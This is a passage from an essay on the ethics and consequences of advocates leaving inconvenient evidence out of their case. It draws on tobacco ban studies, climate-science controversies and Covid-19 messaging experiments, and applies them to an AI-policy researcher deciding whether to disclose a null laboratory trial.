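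Glantz (2016), in *Why the data in latest study on smoke free laws*, makes a more technical objection to Ho's method. He argues that with a separate trend for each of 1,901 counties, the model has thousands of overlapping variables that can mask a real effect. He also points out that smoking increases the risk of hip fractures, so a ban that appeared to reduce them might really have done so. The worry about overlapping variables is reasonable. The hip-fracture argument is weaker because smoking damages bones slowly, and the question is whether bans prevent fractures almost immediately. Glantz also says that Shetty's team looked only at state laws, but their 2009 paper describes data on city and county laws too.

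The null results also need careful interpretation. Shetty's interval for working-age adults ran from a fall of 10.2% to a rise of 1.7%, so a useful benefit remains possible. Among people aged 65 and over, the largest fall in the interval was 3.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a 15% drop in that age group. Bans may also have a larger effect in countries where people breathe more smoke beforehand. Many American employers had already restricted smoking before governments acted, and Shetty's team warns that results from Scotland and Italy may not carry over to the United States.

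Most reviewers agree with the campaigners that smoking bans have an effect. Frazer, Callinan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, in *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure*. They concluded that bans improve health, with the clearest evidence on admissions for acute heart conditions. Akter, Islam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 144 studies of tobacco policies in *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes* and linked smoke-free laws to about 10% lower odds of cardiovascular events. Any bias in which studies get published also affects these reviews, and the National Academies list publication bias among the limits of the key studies. Bans probably bring a modest benefit in many places, but the 40% figure was never a fair summary of what a town could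 expect.

### A campaigner criticises his own side

Siegel, who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised other campaigners in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* (Siegel, 2007). He objected to claims that 20 or 30 minutes of second-hand smoke could give a healthy person a heart attack. The Helena study made a different claim about heart attacks.

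In one of his examples, Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking group, wrote to every member of the New Hampshire House of Representatives to urge a smoking ban in restaurants and bars. The group told them that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, had warned that 30 minutes of exposure to drifting smoke could raise a non-smoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to a smoker's level.

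According to Siegel, the CDC had said only that 30 minutes of smoke changes how the lining of a non-smoker's arteries works, by about as much as in active smokers. That came from an experiment on volunteers, which also found no effect on their resting blood flow to the heart. Siegel points out that a single high-fat meal also impairs the arteries for several hours, and nobody tells the public that one such meal could kill a healthy person. Repeated exposure over years can cause heart disease, but half an hour can't create the narrowed arteries that make most heart attacks possible.

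He accepted that a brief exposure might trigger a heart attack in someone who already had severe coronary disease, and he might not have objected if the campaigners had said they meant only such people. Adding that qualification would have taken a few words, and the argument for smoke-free bars would still have held, because bar staff breathe smoke every working day.

Siegel gave a practical and an ethical reason for his criticism. He argued that the public can't tell sound claims from exaggerated ones, so people who catch campaigners exaggerating may stop believing the sound claims too. He also thought people have a right to accurate information about their health, which campaigners should not violate even if doing so saved lives.

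By his account, other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, and the managers of an email discussion list expelled him. He says nobody offered a scientific defence of the claims. In *Helena Miracle?* (2016), a blog post about Ho's study, he adds that conferences stopped inviting him and that he could no longer get research grants. This is one side of a bitter quarrel. But people in a field that treats its critics this way will find it harder to notice its mistakes, because anyone with doubts can see what happens to those who speak up.

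In 2007 Siegel warned that exaggeration would undermine the movement's effectiveness, but this argument held up less well than he expected. In 2016 he wrote that the groups that shut him out perhaps "knew what they were doing", because the public had accepted their claims and one new study would not change that. By January 2014, according to Ho and colleagues, 49.1% of Americans lived under comprehensive smoking bans. Campaigners might have won those bans without the exaggerated claims, since they had good evidence on cancer and chronic heart disease. Still, this case is not proof that overstating evidence always comes back to hurt advocates.

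Opponents did use the admissions. *Another Multi-City Study Finds No Link Between Smoking Bans and Heart Attack*, a column in the libertarian magazine Reason, draws on Siegel's reading of a study by Mathews. Mathews had found a 3% drop in heart attacks, and the column reports Siegel's observation that this was smaller than the recent decline nationwide. It also notes that Mathews found no significant drop in the 43 cities that had meaningfully tightened their laws. The column's argument works because campaigners had promised much more than 3%, and the study would not have embarrassed them if they had promised a small and uncertain benefit.

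### "Evidence-based AI policy"

The history of tobacco has given people who want to regulate AI a reason to distrust demands for more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a powerful industry facing regulation benefits from casting doubt on the risks and insisting that governments wait. They see this pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations, which are not easy to tell apart, and invite readers to guess who is talking about what. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

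They complain that the available evidence leans one way, though they don't oppose evidence itself. AI companies choose what to disclose, and they fund or employ many of the researchers. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks for reasons unrelated to how serious they are.

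The quotation game shows that AI sceptics and tobacco companies used similar rhetoric, but not that the sceptics are wrong. By 1965 the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the companies knew more than they admitted. But someone who said in 2024 that there was little direct evidence of AI helping to cause mass casualties may simply have been describing the state of the research. Whether such a statement is a delaying tactic or a fair summary depends on the evidence in each debate.

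Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell mainly criticize a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and his co-authors point out that five of the 17 had ties to AI businesses that the essay did not disclose. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller version in the journal Science, and this version listed its authors' ties to companies. They acknowledge that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to play up uncertainty. They argue that governments should act while they wait for evidence, by encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

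This is close to what Casper and his co-authors want. They propose 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, and they argue that not understanding a risk is a reason to regulate how companies develop AI. The remaining dispute is over how much proof a government needs before it limits what companies may build, and the researcher drafting her submission is asking for such limits. Bommasani's group also wants to know the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured almost exactly that.

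If she reports the trial, an AI company could quote her sentence about it and leave out the rest, as cigarette companies did with other people's caveats. She can make this harder by putting the result and its main weakness in the same sentence: the trial found no significant benefit from AI but was too small to rule one out. A lobbyist could still quote only half the sentence, but anyone who looked it up would see the omission.

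Leaving out the trial would do little to stop a company from using it. The tobacco industry paid people to search the literature for helpful studies, and a large AI company can easily do the same. The staffer might then first hear of the trial from the company and wonder why the advocate hadn't mentioned it.

She is, however, in a weaker position than the anti-smoking campaigners were. They could have given up Helena and the 30-minute claim and still had decades of research on cancer and chronic heart disease. The evidence that AI helps novices make viruses is much thinner, so disclosing the trial weakens her case more. She will therefore be more tempted to leave it out, but it also matters more to the staffer, who has little else to judge her recommendation by.

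## Climate science: warnings, omitted caveats and public trust

Climate scientists have also been tempted to leave out doubts, and Stephen Schneider described this temptation more openly than most. Schneider, a climatologist who later taught at Stanford University, wanted governments to act and testified before the US Congress dozens of times. He also thought hard about how this advocacy affected his duties as a scientist.

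### The double ethical bind

In October 1989 the magazine Discover printed an interview in which Schneider said that scientists in effect promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, which takes public support and media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios", simplify, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

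Schneider (1988) had already used the phrase in an editorial for his journal, Climatic Change, about how to discuss the greenhouse effect in public, so he hadn't been caught off guard.

The Detroit News later printed a shortened version, which ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) sets beside the original. The newspaper cut the promise to tell the whole truth, the mention of disastrous climate change, the sentence about the bind and the final hope of being both effective and honest. In the shortened version, Schneider seemed to recommend frightening people and hiding his doubts. The student who ran ClimateSight found thousands of copies of it online and emailed Schneider, who called it "a major misquote". The Economist quoted him in 2002, in an extract that starts just after the passage about the whole truth. Loder's *Sorry Stephen* (2010) reproduces that extract.

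The economist Julian Simon, who argued that human welfare and the environment were improving, went further and attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said. In March 1996 Simon wrote in the newspaper of the American Physical Society that Schneider had said "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". After the issue was printed, Simon told the editor that the quotation was false. Schneider (1996) replied in the same newspaper, printing the full passage and saying that he had explained its context to Simon months earlier, during a televised debate.

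Unlike Simon, who had invented a sentence, the Detroit News printed almost entirely Schneider's own words, but its cuts would still have given readers a false idea of what he thought. His critics were accusing him of leaving out inconvenient qualifications, and the accusation was convincing because they had omitted the qualifications in his own statement.

Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, not defending exaggeration. He suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from newspaper columns to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. People who quoted him usually left out these suggestions.

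Paul Roman, a reader in Germany, agreed that Simon had misquoted Schneider but thought the full quotation was nearly as bad. In his letter, *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, Roman argued that scientists have no alternative to being honest, so there is nothing to balance. He has a point, because Schneider conceded that effectiveness and honesty can conflict when he said he hoped to be both effective and honest, and he never said in the interview which should take priority.

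Writing at several lengths also has a weakness, because it protects only readers who go on to the book, and most people stop at the column. If the AI researcher followed Schneider's advice and put the laboratory trial in an annex, or in a longer paper on her website, the staffer who condenses her submission into a briefing note might never see it.

By 2001 Schneider had become stricter, or at least clearer. According to Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (2001), he warned a seminar that when a scientist takes a position, people in politics assume the scientist is suppressing contrary evidence, as they would. He used the term "courtroom epistemology" for the belief that "it is not my job to make my opponent's case", which he considered normal in politics but unacceptable in science. He wanted scientists who advocate to learn their own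 biases from colleagues' criticism, give explicit probabilities, label speculation and never hype. He also thought that scientists who stayed out of public debate left the explaining to less qualified people.

### A graph with one line cut short

In 2000 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, published its yearly statement on the global climate with a graph on the cover. Three lines showed temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere over the past thousand years, and all three rose steeply in the twentieth century. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings, corals, ice cores and lake sediments.

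One of the lines came from tree rings that Keith Briffa had analysed at the Climatic Research Unit of the University of East Anglia, in England. After about 1960 his tree-ring data pointed to falling temperatures while thermometers showed warming. Phil Jones, who worked in the same unit, prepared the graph. He cut Briffa's series at 1960 and continued it with thermometer readings, and added recent thermometer readings to the other two lines. In November 1999 he emailed colleagues that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline".

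The missing stretch mattered because the WMO wanted the graph to show that the twentieth century was unusually warm for the millennium. If these trees failed to register the warmth of the late twentieth century, they might also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages, which would make the comparison less secure. Readers therefore had reason to be less confident in the tree-ring line, though not in the thermometer readings. Researchers had been open with one another about the problem, and Briffa's unit discussed it in its own papers.

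Readers of the cover could not have known that one of its series stopped in 1960. The caption in the WMO's statement (2000) lists tree rings and other natural records "along with historical and long instrumental records" and refers readers to page 4. That page includes margins of error and a remark that the natural archives are imperfect, but nothing about the series ending in 1960.

They found out in November 2009, when about 1,000 of the unit's emails appeared online without authorisation, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Some commentators wrongly took "the decline" to mean that the planet was cooling and scientists were covering it up. The university asked Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, to lead an independent review.

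In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) had no doubt about the scientists' rigour and honesty, and found no behaviour that might undermine the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But they called the cover graph "misleading" because readers were not told that one series stopped in 1960 or that the lines joined tree-ring estimates to thermometer readings. They saw nothing wrong with ending a series early or joining two kinds of data, provided the scientists disclosed it, ideally in the figure and otherwise in the caption or text.

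People still disagree about what Jones intended. He told the review that by "trick" he meant the best way of doing something, according to WeatherWatch's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty*. Geoffrey Boulton, a member of Russell's panel, told The Independent that nobody had meant to mislead, since the true position was explained elsewhere in the document. His explanation is hard to reconcile with page 4. *The Original Hide-the-Decline* (2014), from Climate Audit, a blog critical of this research, still called the scientists' exoneration "totally undeserved".

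The omission did harm, whatever the intent behind it. Russell's team considered the WMO statement a minor document, without the standing of an IPCC report, and noted that it barely discussed the graph. Yet years later, a few words about the graph became the best-known evidence cited against climate science. The team also found a consistent pattern of too little openness at the unit and the university, including signs that someone might have deleted emails to make them unavailable to future requests. In the team's view, a lack of openness can badly damage a reputation because it feeds allegations of a cover-up.

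### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The second volume of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, on the impacts of climate change, put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high". The next sentence contradicted this, forecasting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The first area figure was also wrong, since the glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

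Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the sentences in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*. The IPCC had relied on a report by the conservation group WWF, which cited a 1999 New Scientist article about an unpublished study. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The figures in the second sentence seem to come from a 1996 document about all the world's glaciers, which gave the year as 2350. For the Himalayan claim to be true, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the previous four decades.

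At least three reviewers, including the government of India, objected before publication, according to Scientific American. The ecologist David Saltz pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other. *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*, in Inside Climate News, reports that India asked the authors to support the "very drastic conclusion" with a reference or delete it. Another reviewer supplied references with different conclusions, which would have led the authors to two more cautious peer-reviewed articles. The authors left both sentences in.

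Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on a different chapter, also says he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author, a few months before publication and urged him to withdraw the claim. Lal denies receiving the letter, according to press coverage quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010).

The error became public in the winter after the email leak. In a statement that January, the IPCC (2010) regretted that it had applied its standards poorly, but defended its broader conclusion that mountain glaciers would lose ice faster and reduce water supplies. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, noted that the first volume of the same assessment had a sound 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice, and that fixing the mistake meant deleting two sentences. But people who relied on the second volume to plan for water shortages had no reason to check it against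 the first.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, said that the glacier mistake came from "not paying close enough attention" and that the errors had dented the IPCC's credibility. On his account, the episode was carelessness rather than strategic omission. But the reviewers' comments had given the authors contrary evidence, and the report included none of it.

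*Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) also reports a finding that comes closer to deliberate selection. Most policymakers read only the short summary of each volume. A Dutch government agency had found that the summary of the second volume focused more on the harms of climate change than the full volume did, and that the participating governments had agreed to this approach. The council's committee added that the authors had sometimes attached "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute.

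The committee proposed that the IPCC's review editors, who oversee each chapter, make sure that authors address reviewers' comments and that the text covers real controversies. It wanted lead authors to record that they had considered the full range of thoughtful views, including those left out of the report. It said authors should give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes backed by enough evidence. The committee also proposed a small executive committee that could approve corrections between annual meetings, and the IPCC later set one up.

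It also said the IPCC's leaders had to stop making remarks that sounded like support for particular policies, because "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". That may be right for a body that governments created to be neutral, but the evidence suggests otherwise for individual scientists.

### An author who accused himself

In the third episode, the lead author himself revealed the omission. On 30 August 2023 Nature published a paper on California wildfires by Patrick Brown and seven co-authors. They used machine learning to estimate how temperature affects the risk that a fire will grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day, then worked out how the fires of 2003 to 2020 would have behaved without human-caused warming. They found that warming had made days of such growth about 25% more frequent on average.

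Less than a week later, Brown published an essay in The Free Press under the headline "I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published". He wrote that he had studied only the effect of warming and had deliberately not measured other important causes, such as poor forest management and the growing number of fires that people start. He believed that measuring them would have diluted the story that journals like Nature want to tell. He did not think the paper was wrong, but he thought it was less useful than it could have been to people trying to prevent fires.

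Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, denied that the journal had a preferred narrative and said that Brown's account of his own conduct described poor research practice. She also pointed to the peer-review file published with the paper. Reviewers had raised the absence of factors other than climate, and the authors had argued against adding them. Brown answered that the reviewers had not objected to a study of warming alone. Steven Davis, one of his co-authors, told reporters that nobody could know whether Nature would have rejected a fuller paper.

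The peer review file weakens Brown's case against Nature, because the journal's reviewers asked about the things he says the journal did not want. But the file can't show what he expected when he designed the study, and researchers who guess what editors like will narrow their work before any editor sees it.

A careful reader of his paper, unlike a viewer of the WMO graph, could see what the 25% left out, because he and his co-authors said they were changing temperature and dryness while holding other conditions fixed. Studying one cause is also ordinary science. The risk arises when someone quotes the paper in a policy document as a full account of why Californian fires have grown worse.

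Brown was not neutral either. He worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that argues for technology and adaptation and has often criticised mainstream climate advocacy, and his confession supported that outlook. That doesn't make his account false, but it is a reason to read the peer-review file alongside the essay.

### What open advocacy costs

Many scientists avoid taking positions because they expect to lose credibility. An advice column in Undark, an online science magazine, describes researchers who fear for their funding, their careers or, in one case, a visa. It also notes that recent studies do not show that advocacy automatically reduces a scientist's credibility.

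John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in Environmental Communication in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 1,200 American adults to read one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist, "Dave Wilson". In the mildest, he reported a recent finding. In two others, he described the risks of climate change or set out the pros and cons of policies. In the remaining three, he urged people to act without saying how, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, or called for more nuclear power stations. Participants then rated how credible he was.

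The climate scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups and fell only when he called for nuclear power. Calling for limits on coal did not hurt his credibility, so naming a specific policy can't have been the problem. Participants may have disliked nuclear power or found it strange for a climate scientist to support it, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right. None of the posts changed how much participants trusted climate scientists in general.

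The experiment is good evidence for a limited claim, that the researcher probably gains little by hiding her recommendation behind a neutral tone. Participants read a single post by Wilson, a stranger to them, with no opponent attacking him. They were members of the public, and a legislative staffer who deals with lobbyists every day may react differently. No participant learned that Wilson had left something out.

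More recent surveys also find that many people accept scientists as advocates, but many do not. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries for a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour. They found that 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists should not advocate for particular policies. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take part. Surveys like these are also a weaker guide than experiments to how people will treat an actual scientist.

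Experiments have found that signs of party allegiance can reduce trust in scientists and journals. For a 2024 working paper, Eleonora Alabrese and colleagues showed about 1,700 Americans profiles of scientists whose social media posts signalled different political leanings. The more strongly a scientist's posts leaned to either side, the less credible participants found both the scientist and the research, especially when the scientist leaned towards the party they opposed. In an earlier experiment, Floyd Zhang told randomly chosen participants that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted Nature much less, requested fewer of its articles on Covid-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less.

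When a policy is associated with one party, readers can assume that anyone asking for it backs the party. This may partly explain why the results on climate advocacy vary. A researcher who wants limits on AI models can reduce the risk of seeming partisan by leaving parties and candidates out of her submission. Whether she includes the laboratory trial does not affect that risk.

### What exposure costs

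The consequences for scientists who turn out to have left something out are harder to measure. After the email leak and the glacier error, polls in the United States and Britain showed that public confidence in climate science had fallen, and the InterAcademy Council's committee linked the two. But Pew had already found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming dropped from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, the month before the leak. Between those dates, the economy had crashed and climate change had received less news coverage.

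Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, which compared national surveys from before and after the leak. They concluded that the emails had reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources about global warming. Many of the people who lost trust may have been looking for a reason to, but the loss still matters to someone who needs votes from both parties.

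Nationally, the effect on belief did not last. In the same research group's surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010 and was back at 70% by September 2012. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith also found, from Google searches, that the public soon lost interest in the scandal. A whole field with decades of evidence could recover from the damage. An individual author may recover less easily, since people still associate Jones with his phrase, but no survey has tracked that.

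Surveys of this kind also capture reactions to several things at once. People who heard about the emails heard about a misleading graph, rude remarks about critics, resistance to information requests and some commentators' claims of a hoax. Nobody can say how much of the lost trust came from the missing line on the graph.

Small experiments isolate the effects better. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme had people read a science blog in which either its scientist author or someone else pointed out a flaw in the research. Readers who knew of the flaw rated the scientist's expertise lower, but they rated the scientist's integrity higher when the scientist had admitted it. Similarly, Charles Ebersole and colleagues found in 2016 that when a scientist's result failed to hold up in a repeat study, people judged the scientist more favourably for accepting this than for disputing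 it.

Admitting problems does not always restore trust. In a 2020 study by Tobias Wingen and colleagues, learning that many psychology findings had failed to replicate lowered people's trust in the field, and explaining the reforms psychologists had since adopted did not bring it back. A single author who mentions a limitation from the start is in a different position, because the study concerned trust in a whole discipline and participants had just learned of its failures.

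These experiments tested errors and flaws, not the discovery that a scientist had left out a known study because it weakened a recommendation. People would probably judge that more harshly than an honest mistake, since it reflects on the scientist's motives as well as skill, but this is an inference. A randomised experiment found that ordinary policy advocacy does little harm to trust, and surveys mostly agree. The evidence that being caught omitting evidence does more harm comes from surveys with many competing explanations and from experiments on a related question.

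The researcher also has to consider how likely exposure is. The three climate episodes are a poor guide to that because we know about them only because they came to light. A leak exposed the WMO graph after almost ten years, and Brown came forward himself. The trial by Hong and colleagues is already public, so anyone could find it without a leak.

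## Covid-19: what candour about masks and vaccines did to support and trust

Covid-19 allows a better test than the climate surveys, which could not separate the effect of the missing line on a graph from that of everything else people heard that winter. While governments were telling the public about vaccines, several teams ran randomised experiments on how people react to a message that admits a drawback. Between them, the experiments measured both support for the recommendation and trust in the person making it. The pandemic also provides two cases in which American officials told the public one thing and later gave a reason for it that made many people doubt their candour.

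### The advice against masks

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", and that a shortage among health workers would put everybody at risk. 10News printed the tweet in full. Two days later he went further on the television programme Fox & Friends. He said that people who didn't know how to wear a mask touched their faces a lot and could raise their own risk, according to Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?*

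Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, gave similar advice on *60 Minutes* on 8 March. FactCheck.org transcribed the exchange in *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020). Fauci said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask", and that a mask might stop a droplet but would not protect people as well as they thought. When the interviewer asked whether public demand could cause a shortage, Fauci replied, "Exactly, that's the point."

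On 3 April the CDC, the federal health agency, reversed its position and recommended cloth face coverings in public. It cited recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. In June Fauci told TheStreet, a financial news site, that the public-health community had been worried because medical masks "were in very short supply", as Business Insider reported. Critics took this as a confession and accused him and other officials of a "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public's good.

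The record doesn't fit that charge very well. Adams mentioned the shortage in the same tweet and Fauci mentioned it in the same interview, as the Washington Examiner's *Fauci unmasked* acknowledges while reporting the criticism. Some of the change in advice also came from new evidence. Dean Winslow, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, told FactCheck.org that officials in early March did not yet know people could spread the virus without symptoms. That slightly overstates how little they knew, since doctors had been reporting suspected cases of such spread for weeks, but nobody yet knew how common it was.

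The officials did leave out how little they knew about masks. Adams told Fox viewers that masks had "not been proven to be effective" among the general public, which fairly described the research. In his tweet, he presented that lack of proof as a finding that masks did not work. The tweet also confused people who wondered why nurses needed masks so badly if masks didn't stop people catching the virus. Adams didn't explain that nurses are trained to use them and spend all day near sick patients.

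Because officials ran the evidence and the shortage together, nobody could tell how much of the advice rested on each. That mattered to people who already had masks at home. The shortage was a reason not to buy more, or perhaps to give theirs to a hospital, but it was no reason to think that wearing one was useless. Officials could have said in one sentence that they didn't know whether masks protected the public and that hospitals were running out of them. It is impossible to say whether that would have kept as many masks on the shelves.

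In a July 2020 NPR interview, republished by WNYC, Fauci said that the mixed message from the early advice, although well meant, "was detrimental in getting the message across". He was in a good position to judge, but he had no measurements of the effect, and masks had become a partisan issue by then. President Trump had said he wouldn't wear one even as the CDC was recommending them.

Polls can't show how much the changing advice on masks reduced trust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in the autumn of 2023. But school closures, vaccine mandates and a presidential election also happened in that period, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to masks. In an experiment by Jeremy Gretton and colleagues, published in 2021, participants thought less of the health authorities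 when official Covid-19 guidance was described as having been inconsistent. A short warning beforehand that guidance was likely to change removed the effect. So at least some of the harm from a reversal comes from people not expecting one, and officials who admit uncertainty at the start give people a reason to expect it.

### The herd-immunity figure

A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, and outbreaks die out. If one case would infect R people when nobody is immune, the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R. Vaccines are imperfect, so the share of people who need the vaccine is that threshold divided by the vaccine's effectiveness. With a vaccine that blocks 95% of infections, about 70% of people need it if R is 3, and about 84% if R is 5.

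Estimates of R, the virus's reproduction number, varied a good deal in 2020, and so did targets for herd immunity. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (Kerr, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) puts most of the targets between 60% and 80%. Fauci began at around 60% to 70% (The Washington Times, 2020), and by 15 December he was saying 75% to 85% (Governing, 2020).

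Anthony Fauci told The New York Times why he had raised his estimate of the share of people who needed to be immune for herd immunity. When polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had been saying 70% to 75%. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he said, "I thought, I can nudge this up a bit", and he went to 80% or 85%. He added that the real figure might be as high as 90%. Dana Bash read his explanation back to him on CNN's *State of the Union* (2020) on 27 December.

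Bash asked Fauci why he hadn't been straight with people. He replied that these were "pure estimates" and that his range was 70% to 85%. He said he had started from measles, which begins to break through when fewer than 90% of people are vaccinated, and had gone a little lower because the coronavirus spread less easily. When Bash asked again about the polls, he said "it's a bit of that", because he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated, and called the number a "guesstimate".

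The measles argument explains his 85% figure but not his earlier one of 70% to 75%, because his knowledge of measles had not changed in the meantime and, by his own account, the polls had. But his figures stayed within or close to the range scientists could defend, and moving from 70% to 85% corresponds to raising R from about 3 to just over 5. He seems to have picked from an honest range the number he thought his audience would accept. The forensic experts who chose between five-year and ten-year reoffending rates did something similar.

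Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) judge Fauci more severely. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they use this episode to argue that health leaders "strategically misrepresented their beliefs" to persuade people. They are right if Fauci privately thought the herd immunity threshold was 85% or 90% while he was saying 70%. His comments to The New York Times suggest that he did, while his comments to CNN only partly support that reading. In either case, he didn't say how wide the range of estimates was or that he was watching the polls.

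Fauci's motive for first giving a lower figure is easy to understand. When half the country said they would refuse a vaccine, a target of 85% might have persuaded the other half that there was no point. But the public could have coped with "somewhere between 70% and 90%, and we don't know", and he ended up saying more or less that on television. The precise number mattered little in the end, because later variants spread faster and infected vaccinated people too. Nobody can isolate how trust was affected by his admission that polls had influenced his estimates, because it came just as the first doses were reaching hospitals and alongside other news about the vaccines. It did give his critics a quotation to use against him.

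### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this dilemma directly in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*. Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his team registered their plans in advance and ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague statements about a vaccine, while others read specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features.

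Disclosing the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which an official might use to protect uptake, did not increase acceptance. It also lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The AI researcher, though, isn't tempted to be vague. Her draft would describe the study of computer-based tasks specifically and accurately but leave out the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI finished no more often than novices without it. The result of the Covid-19 experiment that applies to her is that disclosure lowers support.

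Kerr and colleagues, describing an earlier report from Petersen's group, say that the vaccine in it was fictional and that the positive message presented it as safe and effective, with 70% efficacy and serious side effects in one person in 10,000. A message disclosing worse features than these describes a worse vaccine, so people who want it less after reading the message are responding sensibly. The same is true of a committee that becomes somewhat less sure about AI and viruses after hearing of the trial. Kerr and colleagues add that the earlier study had no group that read nothing, so it couldn't show which messages had changed people's initial views.

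Citing the rise in trust, Petersen told Medical Xpress that "openness ensures long-term trust," which he thought would be crucial for revaccination or the next health crisis. He may well be right, but a survey experiment measures what people think after reading a short text, and the gain in trust could be gone by the next booster campaign.

Kerr's own experiments, run from Cambridge in January 2021, found no harm from candour. The first divided 2,097 British adults into five groups. One group read nothing, and the other four each read a different text: a table of benefits and harms from the trial of the Moderna vaccine, a set of questions and answers about the same trial, an account of how regulators had approved the vaccines so quickly, or an explanation of how the vaccines work. The table showed that 90.1% of people given the vaccine reported pain at the injection site, compared with 18.8%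 of those given a placebo.

None of the texts significantly changed how effective people thought the vaccines were, how much they worried about side effects, or whether they intended to get vaccinated. In the second experiment, 2,217 people read messages encouraging vaccination, some of which added that vaccines were not perfect and that vaccinated people should keep their distance from others. These caveats did not discourage people, and in some versions the vaccines seemed more effective to readers when the caveats were included.

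A null result is more informative when the study was more likely to detect an effect. Hong's trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds, but Kerr's team planned the first experiment to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect. So we can be fairly confident that the table of harms did little damage.

The difference from Petersen's result probably comes from the strength of the case. A sore arm is a minor drawback of a vaccine that prevents more than 90% of cases of illness, and someone with evidence that strong can list every drawback and lose almost no support. The researcher's evidence on novices and viruses is much weaker, and the trial bears directly on her main claim, so she should expect a result closer to Petersen's.

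### Balance against persuasion

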